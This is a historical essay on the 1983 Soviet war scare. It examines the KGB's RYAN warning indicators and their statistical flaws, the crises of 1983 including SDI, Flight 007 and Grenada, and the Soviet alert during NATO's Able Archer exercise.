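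Many of the political signs appear in any crisis. Officials park at the White House (1.1.6), politicians come back early from holiday (1.2.4) and government departments work through weekends (1.2.5) during a coup or a hostage-taking. The list even includes the arrival of former presidents in Washington (1.1.3), where three of them had gathered in October 1981 on their way to the funeral of Anwar Sadat, the murdered Egyptian president. These signs have some value because they separate tense weeks from quiet ones, and an attack is probably more likely during a crisis. But Soviet leaders could learn that there was a crisis without using spies.

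Other entries treat hostile rhetoric as a sign of preparation for war. Political sign 1.2.7 is a significant increase in anti-Soviet propaganda, and sign 1.2.8 is public claims that Soviet policy has become more aggressive and that the West must take countermeasures. An American government that meant to attack might well prepare the public in this way. So might one that wanted money for defence, faced an election or objected to something the Soviet Union had just done, and democracies are in one of these situations most of the time. Sign 1.1.7 is a fall in the number of meetings that the president and the secretary of state held with journalists. An administration could therefore set off an entry either by criticising the Soviet Union more or by meeting journalists less.

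The search could also produce its own evidence. The indicators under intelligence services included closer surveillance of Soviet staff (2.1.4), travel restrictions on Soviet representatives (2.1.7) and expulsions (2.1.8). Western security services did these things mainly because Soviet officials were spying. The 1983 directive had just required every residency to put its whole staff on RYAN, recruit more agents and watch government buildings. Officers who complied were likely to attract more surveillance, which they would then have to report.

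One event can also cause many signs at once. Suppose American intelligence detects a credible terrorist threat. Guards restrict access to the White House (political 1.3.1) and police take up positions on nearby roofs (1.3.2). Military bases post more sentries (military 1.4.1), and NATO armies do the same (2.4.7). Government buildings restrict entry (intelligence services 2.5.1), officials receive more protection (2.5.3), and security tightens at borders (2.5.4) and airports (2.5.5). That makes eight signs from one threat unrelated to the Soviet Union. The catalogue also contains near-duplicates because it lists American and allied forces separately. A single order cancelling leave across NATO would count as both military 1.4.5 and military 2.4.3.

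Exercises were a particular problem because forces use them to practise the alerts, dispersal and changes of communications they would need in a war, so a realistic exercise produces many of the military signs. Military sign 2.4.1 is the presence of units at increased readiness in garrisons or training areas "under the pretext" of an exercise, and the Centre had told residencies in 1983 to expect such cover. The compilers did notice the overlap, and they limited two signs to activity unconnected with NATO's large command-post exercises. These were unusual staff work at NATO commands (political 4.1.7) and more frequent intelligence summaries (intelligence services 1.1.11). But they did not apply the limit consistently, and an analyst who suspected a cover story would have had little reason to respect it.

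The catalogue contains no signs of peaceful intent, though some could easily have been included. Missile crews keeping to their maintenance schedule, for example, would have been some evidence against an attack in the next few days, and the compilers did list the *suspension* of maintenance as a warning (military 1.2.2). The Stasi's 1986 supplement made even normality suspicious. One of its new indicators was an effort by Western intelligence services "to maintain the usual activity routine" when other events should have made them busier. The Stasi also wanted reports of either an interruption or a marked increase in Allied military travel through East Germany, and of either the reinforcement of Western intelligence stations or a reduction in their activity. Large departures from routine in either direction can be informative, but listing both makes it easier to find an apparent warning sign.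 The services also found grounds for suspicion in reassuring evidence from their own agents. When agents inside NATO reported that the alliance had designed its crisis procedures to warn of a Soviet attack and organise a defence, the KGB and the HV A concluded that NATO could use the same procedures to attack, according to Fischer in Schaefer and colleagues.

The reporting rules made all this worse. Gordievsky said the Centre required residencies to send alarming information even when they did not believe it. The Centre then took alarm at the reports and asked for more. It would also have received the same sign from several capitals at once, which can look like independent confirmation when the reports share a questionnaire. The evidence for this loop comes chiefly from Gordievsky, and Bakatin's account of dull monthly reassurances suggests that it did not run throughout the operation. But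 it fits what Wolf said about orders that were not open to discussion, and the directive certainly rewarded officers who found warning signs.

Fischer calls the whole scheme anachronistic, better suited to an age when states needed weeks to mobilise, and he suspects that the KGB's researchers had gone back to the lessons of 1941. He thinks some of the indicators, such as the slaughter of cattle and the stockpiling of oil, reflected how the Warsaw Pact would itself prepare for war. East Germany was building bunkers for its elite while its officers looked for Western officials moving into theirs. Team B had accused American estimators of the same mirror-imaging. A government planning a surprise nuclear attack would also try hard to avoid a public campaign for blood donors, so a blood drive might be better evidence that a country feared being attacked.

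Shapkin saw part of the difficulty. He warned the East Germans not to be deceived by a large number of Western measures and the indicators that hinted at them. He also reminded them that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily produce every sign on the list. This was true, and it meant that RYAN could do much less to rule out an attack, even in a month with few signs.

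The same argument weakens the signs when they are present, though Shapkin does not seem to have pointed this out, at least in Wolf's record. If full car parks and cancelled holidays are hardly more likely before an attack than in an ordinary month, seeing them is hardly evidence of an attack. The exceptions are signs that are very rare in peacetime, such as a request to use nuclear weapons. Detecting such a request would be strong evidence of an attack, although not detecting one would prove little, since one could be made without being detected. Shapkin proposed keeping only signs that were "indispensable" to a surprise attack, a good rule that would have removed most of the catalogue, including the signs involving livestock.

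### Forty signs and three ways to count them

An invented example shows how much the method of counting matters. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an imminent attack at 1 in 10,000 and watches 40 signs. Each sign appears 50 per cent of the time when an attack is coming and 30 per cent when it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.3, or 5/3. In one report he finds 20 of the signs present. To update his estimate, he writes it as odds of 1 to 9,999, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, and converts the result back into a probability.

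If he counts only the signs that are present and treats them as independent, he multiplies by 5/3 twenty times, or by about 27,000, which takes the odds to 2.7 to 1 in favour of an attack. But the 20 missing signs are evidence too. A sign is absent 50 per cent of the time before an attack and 70 per cent of the time otherwise, so each absence has a ratio of 0.5/0.7, or 5/7. Twenty absences multiply to about 0.0012, which reduces the overall factor to about 33. If he then learns that a single terrorist alert caused all 20 of the signs he saw, he should count them as one sign and multiply by 5/3 only once.

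| Method of counting | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 present signs, treated as independent | (5/3)²⁰ ≈ 27,000 | about 73% |
| 20 present and 20 absent signs, treated as independent | (5/3)²⁰ × (5/7)²⁰ ≈ 33 | about 0.3% |
| 20 present signs, treated as one signal | 5/3 | about 0.02% |

Every row uses the same observations. An analyst who took Shapkin's remark as permission to ignore missing signs, and did not ask whether the observed signs had a common cause, would have concluded that war was more likely than not. For real signs, the right answer would usually lie between the second and third rows, because events are rarely fully independent or all due to one cause.

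Twenty signs out of 40 is still a high count. With these numbers, a peacetime report would include 12 on average, and 20 or more only about once in 160 reports, which is much more often than once in 10,000. If a dozen residencies each reported fortnightly on a separate set of signs, the Centre would receive a count that high about twice a year even if no attack was coming.

Nobody knows whether the KGB added up its signs in this way. Fischer found no ranking, no numerical weights and no threshold at which the watch officers would have declared an attack likely, and the Stasi was still looking for "key indicators" in 1986. A formal tally with bad numbers could have done harm, but someone could have checked it. Without weights, each reader had to form an impression from many reports that a sign had appeared and few or none that a sign was absent.

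Traffic on the circuits for releasing nuclear weapons is a much better sign than any of the 40. The catalogue has several entries of this kind, including the "Whisky" messages (political 3.2.8), the arrival at NATO headquarters of a request to use nuclear weapons (3.2.10) and traffic on Green Pine, a network of radio stations that passed orders to American bombers. A hostage crisis would not lead a NATO commander to request nuclear release. Suppose the KGB would detect such a request before half of all attacks, and at other times would wrongly detect one in only 1 report in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 5,000, so this one sign is as strong as about 17 of the weak ones, even if those are independent, and it raises the chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to about one in three.

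Signs like this are hard to collect and come late, perhaps too late for leaders who wanted warning before the order was given. The Stasi's 77 per cent coverage in 1986 left gaps in the areas that mattered most. Car parks and blood banks were easier to watch, but Stasi officers wanted better monitoring of the Western political and military leadership and admitted that they had no reliable way to monitor the enemy's strategic nuclear forces.

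Even good signs lose much of their value if NATO exercises also produce them. If exercises led the KGB to detect a release request in 1 report in 100, the likelihood ratio would fall from 5,000 to 50 and the chance of attack to about 0.5 per cent. An analyst with the exercise calendar could recover most of that value by discounting the traffic on exercise days and taking it very seriously on other days, but not if he suspected that an exercise was cover for an attack.

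## March to October 1983: the events that raised Soviet fear

The Centre sent its RYAN directive on 17 February 1983. Over the next eight months Soviet leaders had to interpret two speeches by Reagan, a naval exercise off their Pacific coast, the loss of an airliner and an American invasion. The documents show at least three distinct fears, each calling for a different response, although accounts of these months often describe a single mounting fear.

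A leader who fears deliberate attack thinks the Americans may decide to strike, so he looks for their preparations, as the KGB was doing, and may consider striking first. A leader who fears war by miscalculation thinks an accident or a misread move could start a war that neither side wants. He wants restraint and better contact, and a plan to strike first is about the most dangerous thing he could adopt. A leader who fears lasting American superiority expects to lose without a war, as Andropov did when he talked to Mielke about checkmate in 1981, so he builds weapons or tries to stop the other side's. Evidence of one fear is not evidence of the others, though they can strengthen one another, because superiority would make an attack less risky for the attacker, and a government that half expects an attack is more likely to misread an accident.

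### An evil empire and a missile shield

On 8 March Reagan urged a convention of evangelical Christians in Orlando to oppose a freeze on nuclear weapons and not to ignore "the aggressive impulses of an evil empire". Miles points out that Reagan also called in the speech for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals and eventually eliminating them, a passage overshadowed by the famous phrase. A KGB officer looking for signs that Washington was preparing its public for war could have reported the speech as one, but the debate over the freeze explains it at least as well.

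On 23 March Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that he hoped would lead to a partly space-based shield against ballistic missiles. The press soon called it Star Wars. The announcement surprised most of Reagan's cabinet as well as the Kremlin.

Andropov answered in *Pravda* on 27 March. His advisers had urged him not to overreact, according to Fischer's study for the CIA, but he called the shield a "bid to disarm the Soviet Union" and said Reagan was inventing new plans for unleashing a nuclear war and winning it. He also broke a Soviet taboo by giving figures for nuclear weapons in the mass media. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1983), the American ambassador in Moscow, Arthur Hartman, called the tone the sharpest from the top Soviet leader for some time and thought it probably reflected lingering irritation with the Orlando speech.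 Fischer writes that Andropov accused the United States of preparing a first-strike attack. Hartman understood him to mean that Washington wanted the *capability* for a first strike, which would leave the Soviet Union unable to reply. Hartman's version is probably closer to Andropov's main argument, though the remark about unleashing a war partly supports Fischer's.

Andropov argued that a missile shield could be part of an attack, because a shield too weak to stop the whole Soviet arsenal might still stop what remained of it after an American first strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has 6,000 warheads and the shield can stop 500. If the Soviet Union fires everything, the shield stops 8 per cent of the warheads and 5,500 arrive. If an American strike first destroys nine-tenths of the Soviet force, the shield stops 83 per cent of the remaining 600 and only 100 arrive.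 A real retaliation might be even easier to stop, because crews with damaged communications would fire in uncoordinated groups and with fewer decoys.

The shield also lowers the threshold *F*/*W*, the probability of an enemy attack above which a leader would expect smaller losses from striking first than from waiting. If losses were proportional to the warheads that arrive, an American president's threshold would be 600/6,000, or 10 per cent, without the shield and 100/5,500, or just under 2 per cent, with it. But 100 warheads could destroy most large American cities, so no sane president would regard that outcome as acceptable. The assumption that a first strike would destroy nine-tenths of Soviet warheads is also generous to the attacker, since Soviet submarines at sea would probably survive. Nobody had built such a shield or knew how to build one.

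Still, both governments had accepted the underlying logic in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. Andropov said the treaty had inseparably linked offensive and defensive weapons. Hartman noticed that Andropov did not repeat the accusation by TASS, the Soviet news agency, that Reagan's programme would violate the treaty.

A few days after Reagan's announcement, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, spoke privately to Leslie Gelb, an American journalist and former arms control official. Ogarkov said that modern military power depended on computers, that American children played with them, and that the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have one in every office. He thought the country could not catch up without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political revolution. Gelb did not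 publish the conversation until 1992. Although Ogarkov publicly compared the United States to Nazi Germany and demanded more money for arms, his reported remarks to Gelb were about the Soviet Union falling behind and did not mention an American attack.

### Carriers off Kamchatka

That spring the American Pacific Fleet held its largest exercise to date in the north-west Pacific. Forty ships, including three aircraft carrier groups, took part and at one point came within 720 kilometres of the Kamchatka Peninsula and Petropavlovsk, the only Soviet naval base with direct access to the open sea. American submarines and aircraft also operated in the protected waters where the Soviet navy stationed many of its missile submarines, the part of the Soviet force most likely to survive a first strike. Soviet planners could therefore see both the exercise and the missile shield as threats to their ability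 to retaliate.

During the exercise, navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military post on Zelenny, a small island in the Kuril chain that the Soviet Union had occupied in 1945 and Japan still claimed. Fischer dates the flight to 6 April and Air & Space Forces Magazine to 2 April. If the National Security Archive is right to date the Soviet protest to 3 April, the flight cannot have been on 6 April. According to the protest, American planes flew up to 32 kilometres into Soviet airspace and stayed for up to 20 minutes. The staff of the American Joint Chiefs conceded that carrier aircraft "probably did pass over" the islands. The State Department rejected the protest anyway, saying the United States did not regard the territory as Soviet.

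Oleg Sokolov, the Soviet diplomat who delivered the protest, worried that Washington wanted to reopen a quiet territorial dispute. Returning to the subject, he warned that the United States would "bear responsibilities for the consequences" if it did not prevent further flights. This was a warning about a border clash, and nothing in the Archive's account of the exchange shows him calling the flight a rehearsal for nuclear war, although a bombing run does not fit well with a dispute about islands. The Soviet air force seems to have responded in kind. On 6 April the State Department reported that two Soviet aircraft had entered American airspace over Nunivak Island in Alaska, the first such flight by a Soviet bomber since 1969.

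The more dangerous response came from Moscow, where Andropov ordered Soviet forces to shoot down any aircraft they found in Soviet airspace. Jones, citing a second, classified article by Fischer, reports that air-defence commanders learned they would lose their posts if they refused. Some senior officers in the Far East had already lost their posts or been reprimanded after the April flights, and the region's air defences stayed on alert through the summer.

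The Kuril flight belonged to a wider programme. From mid-February 1981 American bombers and fighters had flown towards Soviet borders at irregular intervals, sometimes several times a week, turning back once Soviet radars switched on and units went on alert. The first flights were meant to deter Moscow from using troops against the Solidarity movement in Poland. Later flights were also used to look for gaps in Soviet warning systems and keep Soviet commanders guessing. In August and September 1981 a fleet of 83 American and allied ships sailed into the Norwegian Sea undetected, using radio silence and false radar signals, and four of them then spent nine days near the Soviet bases on the Kola Peninsula. The KGB had been buying American naval codes from a sailor, John Walker, since 1967, but the codes were little help against ships that were not transmitting.

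Fred Iklé, a former Pentagon official, recalled that "nothing was written down" about the flights, so the details come largely from interviews that Peter Schweizer published in 1994 with officials who were proud of them. A history by the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, supports their main point: "these actions were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". American aircraft had already flown at least 10,000 missions along Soviet and Chinese borders in the 1950s and 1960s, often to trigger radars so that they could be detected.

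A country planning a surprise attack would map its rival's radars and warning gaps, but so would a country that wanted to frighten its rival or be ready in case of war. The flights were therefore good evidence of capability but weak evidence of an intention to attack. The chief of naval operations told Congress that the Soviets were "as naked as a jaybird" on Kamchatka, "and they know it". Repeated approaches also created a problem for Soviet commanders, who could not safely ignore the next one but would wear out their crews by treating every approach as a real attack.

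### Andropov's warning to Harriman

On 2 June Andropov received Averell Harriman, who had been the American ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War. Harriman came as a private citizen, but he had consulted Secretary of State George Shultz beforehand and brought a State Department interpreter. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, told Harriman that Moscow considered this the first real meeting between the two countries since Reagan took office.

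Andropov began by saying that there were "indeed grounds for alarm", and he alluded to nuclear war four times in a short statement. He thought awareness of the danger should make both governments show restraint, but he saw none in the Reagan administration, which he thought might be moving towards a "dangerous 'red line'". In the Soviet record, which Miles quotes, he said that war might not come through evil but "could happen through miscalculation", and he called this the two countries' common foe. Harriman concluded that Andropov "seemed to have a real worry" about war through miscalculation.

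Harriman was not a neutral witness, since he had told Shultz that he wished the president would be more careful. But the two sides' records agree on the substance, so he did not invent the worry. It is harder to tell whether Andropov felt it as strongly as he expressed it. Two months later, on 4 August, he told the Politburo to use every available lever on the parliaments and governments of NATO countries to obstruct the new American missiles, and to coordinate "diplomatic propaganda actions". Talk of accidental war would serve that campaign, but a leader who really feared the missiles would have run the same campaign, so the Politburo notes do little to settle the question.

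### Flight 007

Early on 1 September, Japanese time, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul, and killed all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. Air-defence units had tracked it for more than an hour and attacked as it was about to leave Soviet airspace for the second time. The units were on alert because of the April flights, and their commanders knew that officers who let intruders escape had been punished. American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft regularly flew a similar route. Gordievsky heard that eight of the eleven radars on Kamchatka and Sakhalin were out of order, though James Oberg, who studied the case closely, doubts that this was the cause.

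Reagan called the attack "an act of barbarism". By the next day, analysts at the CIA and the National Security Agency had concluded that the Soviets probably did not know the plane was an airliner, but the administration never withdrew the charge of deliberate murder. Moscow said nothing about the loss until 6 September. On 9 September Ogarkov told a two-hour press conference that the plane was on a spying mission and that the pilot had tried to make radio contact and fired tracer shots in warning. In 1991 the pilot, Gennady Osipovich, said that these details were false and that the military had ordered him to lie.

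In private, Soviet officials lied about the details but seem to have believed the central accusation. On 19 September Kryuchkov told Mielke that the authorities had been "absolutely convinced" the plane was on a reconnaissance mission and would not have knowingly shot down an airliner. In December the Defence Ministry and the KGB sent the Politburo a memorandum calling the flight a "political provocation" by the American special services. They wrote that the Americans wanted either to collect data on Soviet air defences or, if the Soviets stopped the flight, to use its loss for a worldwide campaign against them. They also advised the Politburo not to admit that the Soviet navy had recovered the flight recorders, because the tapes tended to support the American account and the ministry and the KGB could not prove that the plane had been spying. The ministry had an obvious interest in the theory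 because it had shot the plane down. But the officials kept their conclusion even while telling their superiors that the evidence pointed the other way, so they had probably persuaded themselves.

A suspicious reader could see the affair as a probe of air defences over the Far East, like those of April, followed by a propaganda campaign that helped Reagan's defence budget through Congress. On that reading the Americans were ruthless, but their aim was to spy and win a political battle. The Soviet mistake itself was a warlike act caused by miscalculation. Frightened commanders under strict orders misidentified an aircraft and killed 269 people, and both governments then treated the error as the other side's deliberate act.

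### A false alarm and an angry statement

On 26 September the computers at a Soviet early-warning centre reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says he broke protocol by not informing his superiors, but in most accounts he reported the alarm to them as false. He later said that the system showed only five missiles, and that he reasoned nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. His reasoning was sound, because a report of five launches was more likely to come from a faulty satellite system than from an American first strike, which would involve hundreds. Petrov also had more time than he would have had against a Pershing II launched from West Germany.

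The incident remained secret until the 1990s, so it did not affect the public mood. Andropov was in hospital when it happened, and it is unclear what he learned of it. The incident is evidence that accidental war was possible, regardless of what Soviet leaders feared at the time.

On 28 September Andropov issued a formal statement on relations with the United States. He blamed the airliner's loss on a "sophisticated provocation", spoke of a "military psychosis" in Washington, and wondered whether the Reagan administration had any brakes. He said recent events had ended for good any illusion that its policy would improve. He had probably held that view for some time, since *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* describes him as convinced that no agreement was possible while Reagan was president.

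Oleg Troyanovsky, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, sent the text of Andropov's statement to the secretary-general the next day for circulation (*Lettre datée du 29 septembre 1983, adressée au Secrétaire général*, 1983). Andropov was therefore addressing foreign governments as well as Soviet citizens, and some of the anger was meant for those governments. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, American diplomats weighed the statement's pessimism against his assurance that Soviet policy was "not based on emotion", and thought he had left room to study American proposals on the missiles in Europe.

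Two weeks later Sergei Vishensky, a *Pravda* columnist with probable KGB connections, had lunch with Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff. Matlock believed that someone in the Soviet regime was using Vishensky to send a message. Vishensky said that many ordinary people were asking if war was imminent. The leaders, by contrast, were in his account convinced that Reagan wanted to bring their system down, and saw no choice but to "hunker down and fight back". KGB officers in Ukraine had also reported that some citizens compared the situation with 1939–1941. Soviet newspapers had been telling people for months that Washington was planning a nuclear war, so the public's fear is weak evidence of what the leaders believed.

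### Ustinov in Berlin, and Grenada

On 20 October the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers held a secret emergency meeting in East Berlin about the American missiles. The Soviet minister, Dmitry Ustinov, was a member of the Politburo. His *Statement by CPSU Central Committee and USSR Minister of Defense* (1983) describes the new American weapons as means for a first strike or "decapitation strike", and the Pershing and cruise missiles as part of a plan to gain superiority and "conduct a nuclear first strike". He expected American strategic warheads to increase from about 11,000 to 16,000. He also listed Reagan's "crusade" against communism, the loss of flight 007, which he too called an American provocation, and Western exercises, which he said were growing in scope every year. NATO's autumn exercises were still under way when he spoke.

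Ustinov mostly proposed a military buildup. The Soviet Union would end its moratorium on new medium-range missiles in its European territory and deploy more of them there, and its allies would have to contribute more. He wanted Soviet forces, especially those facing west, to be permanently ready for combat. He also wanted the alliance's forces to be superior to NATO's, though he had just said that the Soviet Union did not seek nuclear superiority. The Warsaw Pact's *Protocol of the extraordinary meeting of the Committee of Ministers for Defense* (1983) begins the ministers' own assessment with the Western drive for military superiority.

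Five days later American troops invaded Grenada, a Caribbean island where a communist faction had overthrown and killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop. Reagan said he was protecting the roughly one thousand American medical students there. Miles writes that many officials in the East, and some people in the West, then questioned their assumptions about American restraint. His example is Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, asking sarcastically whether Washington would now spread the American way of life to the whole world. But the record Miles cites is of a meeting on 15 and 16 October, before the invasion, so unless the record is misdated, Gromyko must have had something else in mind.

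The American invasion of Grenada showed that Reagan would use force to remove a government friendly to Moscow, but an attack on a tiny island that could not retaliate was poor evidence that he was ready to attack a nuclear power. The invasion could also have worried anyone who relied on RYAN. Reagan decided on it on 22 October and the troops landed on the 25th, while residencies reported once a fortnight.

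### Which fear the documents show

| Document | Audience | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Andropov's *Pravda* interview, March | Public | Superiority, which would make a first strike possible |
| Protest over the Kurils, April | American diplomats | A border clash, which is a form of miscalculation |
| Talk with Harriman, June | American visitor | Miscalculation |
| Politburo notes, August | Soviet leaders | Superiority, through the new missiles |
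| Andropov's statement, September | Public | Superiority, and American recklessness |
| Ustinov's speech, October | Allied ministers, in secret | Superiority, and deliberate attack as its purpose |
| Memorandum on flight 007, December | Soviet leaders | Spying and propaganda, none of the three directly |

Soviet leaders expressed their fear of American superiority in secret as well as in public, which is a good reason to think it was real. They raised the risk of miscalculation mainly with Western visitors. In January, Andropov told Hans-Jochen Vogel that the man at the nuclear button could be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict". The subject was tactful because a host could warn of accidents without accusing his guest's country of planning a war. But the orders to shoot down intruders made an accident more likely, which suggests that Andropov gave this risk less weight when dealing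 with his own forces.

The evidence that Soviet leaders feared a deliberate attack comes mostly from a secret speech by Ustinov, the defence minister. Because it was secret, he was not trying to frighten Western voters, though he did want his allies to spend more. He told them that the Americans were acquiring the means for a first strike and intended to use them, but he gave no date and did not say that an attack was close. If he had expected one that autumn, he would hardly have spent so much of the speech on re-equipment that would take years. The Politburo papers are weaker evidence because, as the National Security Archive points out, Andropov was by then making the important decisions with his advisers at his hospital bedside, where nobody is known to have kept minutes.

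## November 1983: the Able Archer exercise

NATO's autumn exercises, which Ustinov had complained about to his allies in October, ended with Able Archer 83. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise decisions and messages with few or no troops in the field. NATO held Able Archer every year to rehearse the move from conventional to nuclear war.

The whole autumn programme was called Autumn Forge. In 1983 it included Reforger, an airlift of more than 16,000 American troops to Europe, and Confident Enterprise, in which some of them practised a counterattack with the West German army. Estimates of Autumn Forge's size vary widely. The Nuclear Museum counts six exercises and about 100,000 troops, while Miles counts more than twenty exercises in one phase alone. The East German defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, expected 250,000 people, and Ustinov later wrote of 300,000.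 Field exercises on that scale could hide the start of an invasion in a way that Able Archer could not, but Able Archer's staff were practising the messages that would start a nuclear war.

### The fictional war

NATO's scenario set "Blue", or NATO, against "Orange", a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact. Orange changes its leaders and sets out to reverse Blue's gains in the Persian Gulf. It starts proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen, and by early autumn it is invading Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November its troops cross into West Germany, using chemical weapons. Blue responds with chemical weapons but cannot stop the advance.

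The nuclear part ran from 7 to 11 November. Staff at SHAPE, NATO's headquarters near Mons in Belgium, worked with military cells in London and Washington to rehearse requesting permission to use nuclear weapons, obtaining it, and passing the order to the units that would fire. According to Miles, the first imaginary strikes fell on East European cities on 9 November and were meant to make Orange give up. In the scenario, Orange kept advancing and NATO launched an all-out nuclear attack.

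British intelligence reported in March 1984 that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for the move to nuclear war in that year's exercise, and that headquarters had sent more messages to the units below them (quoted in National Security Archive, 2025). In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at General Alert, the highest stage, but in 1983 messages sent before the exercise moved them up from normal readiness one stage at a time. Anyone listening would therefore have heard unfamiliar message formats and something closer to a real crisis than in any previous year.

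These early messages may explain why historians disagree about when Able Archer began. Jones and Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, debated the date in a 2017 exchange of letters, Unredacted's *War Scare*. Jones gives 7 November, citing an American air force report written three weeks after the exercise. Barrass prefers 2 November, the British date. Both could be right if the alert messages started on the 2nd and the formal exercise on the 7th.

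Jones and Barrass also disagree about whether real units took part. Jones cites an American sergeant who remembered moving Pershing missiles from their bases into the woods around Ulm, Schwäbisch Gmünd and Heilbronn and hearing "novel" radio messages. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel that reviewed the episode in 1990, heard that American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. Barrass replies that neither account has a date, and that units practised such things all year. The missiles would also have been the old Pershing IAs, which could not reach the Soviet Union, because NATO's first Pershing IIs did not become operational until December. Barrass accepts, though, that SHAPE may have used Able Archer to check whether nuclear units could disperse and perhaps load dummy bombs, so it may have been slightly more than a command-post exercise.

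Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said in a 1989 interview that Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs did not take part in the exercise. Miles says that NATO's supreme commander also stayed out, and that the National Security Council wanted their absence to show that this was only a rehearsal. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, kept an ordinary schedule. Her engagement diary for 7–11 November shows two days in Bonn with the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and meetings in London with the Canadian prime minister and an American deputy secretary of state. This was some evidence against an attack. A suspicious officer could have taken the meetings for allied consultations before one, though there is no sign that any did.

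### What the Warsaw Pact knew

On 14 September Hoffmann told Erich Honecker, the East German leader, that the exercise would go much as in previous years, with fewer troops working more efficiently. He presented it as a way for the United States to tighten control over its allies' armies and showed no alarm about the nuclear part.

Miles gives more weight to an East German military report that set out much of the script in advance, including five days of limited nuclear use. According to the report, NATO was rehearsing escalation to meet the exercise's objectives, not because of its real assessment of the international situation. But the title refers to the "upcoming" Wintex/Cimex 83, a separate NATO exercise held that February and March. Miles says the report covers both exercises because the Warsaw Pact's analysts treated them as linked. If the report predates Wintex/Cimex, it also predates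 Flight 007, the Grenada invasion and the missile shield speech, so it is weak evidence of what anyone thought in November.

The Czechoslovak military report on Autumn Forge has the opposite problem, since it dates from 1984, when the analysts already knew that the exercise had ended harmlessly. Its section on Able Archer takes up little more than a page and lists three purposes: to practise top-level consultation on using nuclear weapons, to test readiness down the chain of command, and to test whether command posts could launch the missiles. The analysts understood the exercise correctly and apparently did not think it needed a longer account.

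According to American intelligence quoted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* (2021), Soviet, East German, Czechoslovak and Polish units had orders to concentrate on the exercise from 1 November, in an "unprecedented" effort to collect technical intelligence. The same passage cites a man, whose identity is still secret, who had been trying to find out about a major NATO exercise in response to a year-old, high-priority request from Moscow for any sign of an American pre-emptive nuclear strike. This connects the RYAN requirements with NATO's exercises more directly than most of the evidence does, but it does not show what Moscow concluded.

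Gelii Batenin, who worked in the Soviet General Staff, said in 1993 that Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order. Kryuchkov later said much the same. Both men were speaking long afterwards, and the new message formats may have made a real order harder to recognise than they remembered. Still, officers who trusted this monitoring had better grounds for reassurance than counts of parked cars could give them.

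The Warsaw Pact also had a spy inside NATO headquarters in Brussels, Rainer Rupp, a West German who worked for the Stasi. According to Miles, he reported no sign during Able Archer that NATO was preparing for war. But Jones points out that in the same interview Rupp remembered being told that "the Russians are really scared", and that in 2015 he said the Soviets had been completely convinced that the exercise was cover for a real strike. Barrass thinks the 2015 remark should be taken with "a good pinch of salt".

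Rupp is an excellent witness that NATO was not preparing for war, because he could see this for himself, but he knew about the mood in Moscow only from what others told him. His reports could have calmed Soviet leaders only if the Stasi passed them on quickly and the Soviets believed them, and none of the published evidence shows either. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November the Centre sent its residencies urgent telegrams about an American alert, a claim that historians still dispute.

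### The Soviet alert

| Date | In the exercise | On the Soviet side | Evidence for the Soviet entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Not yet begun | Intelligence units concentrate on Able Archer | American intelligence |
| 2 November | Alert messages probably begin | Some forces go to higher readiness | Barrass, who cites no document in his letter |
| 7 November | Nuclear part begins | Some missile crews on higher alert over a national holiday | Recollection |
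| 9 November | First imaginary nuclear strikes | Alert ends | Mainly recollection |
| 11 November | Exercise ends | Last date in an American message about the alert in Poland | American intelligence |

The Soviet air force's reaction is the best documented, although nearly all the evidence comes from the American side. *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), a memorandum that Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots wrote as he retired, describes an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland. Perroots had been the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise. Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet air forces, had ordered the alert, which included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots relied on American signals intelligence that the National Security Agency had written up in December 1983.

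The 16th Air Army in East Germany was also on alert. According to The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets* (2021), one squadron in each fighter-bomber regiment, usually one of three, was ordered to arm its aircraft with nuclear bombs and be ready within 30 minutes to destroy "first-line enemy targets".

Miles replied in War on the Rocks that the claim about arming aircraft was the opinion of Perroots's analysts. He is right that it is an inference, and no Soviet order or logbook has come out to confirm it. The evidence for the alert itself is stronger. Two senior CIA officials who answered Perroots in 1989 described an "abnormally high alert posture" among Soviet air forces in Central Europe and attributed it to the exercise. The State Department printed Perroots's memorandum and the CIA reply in 2021 but removed both when it republished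 the volume in 2025, so readers now depend on copies the National Security Archive has posted.

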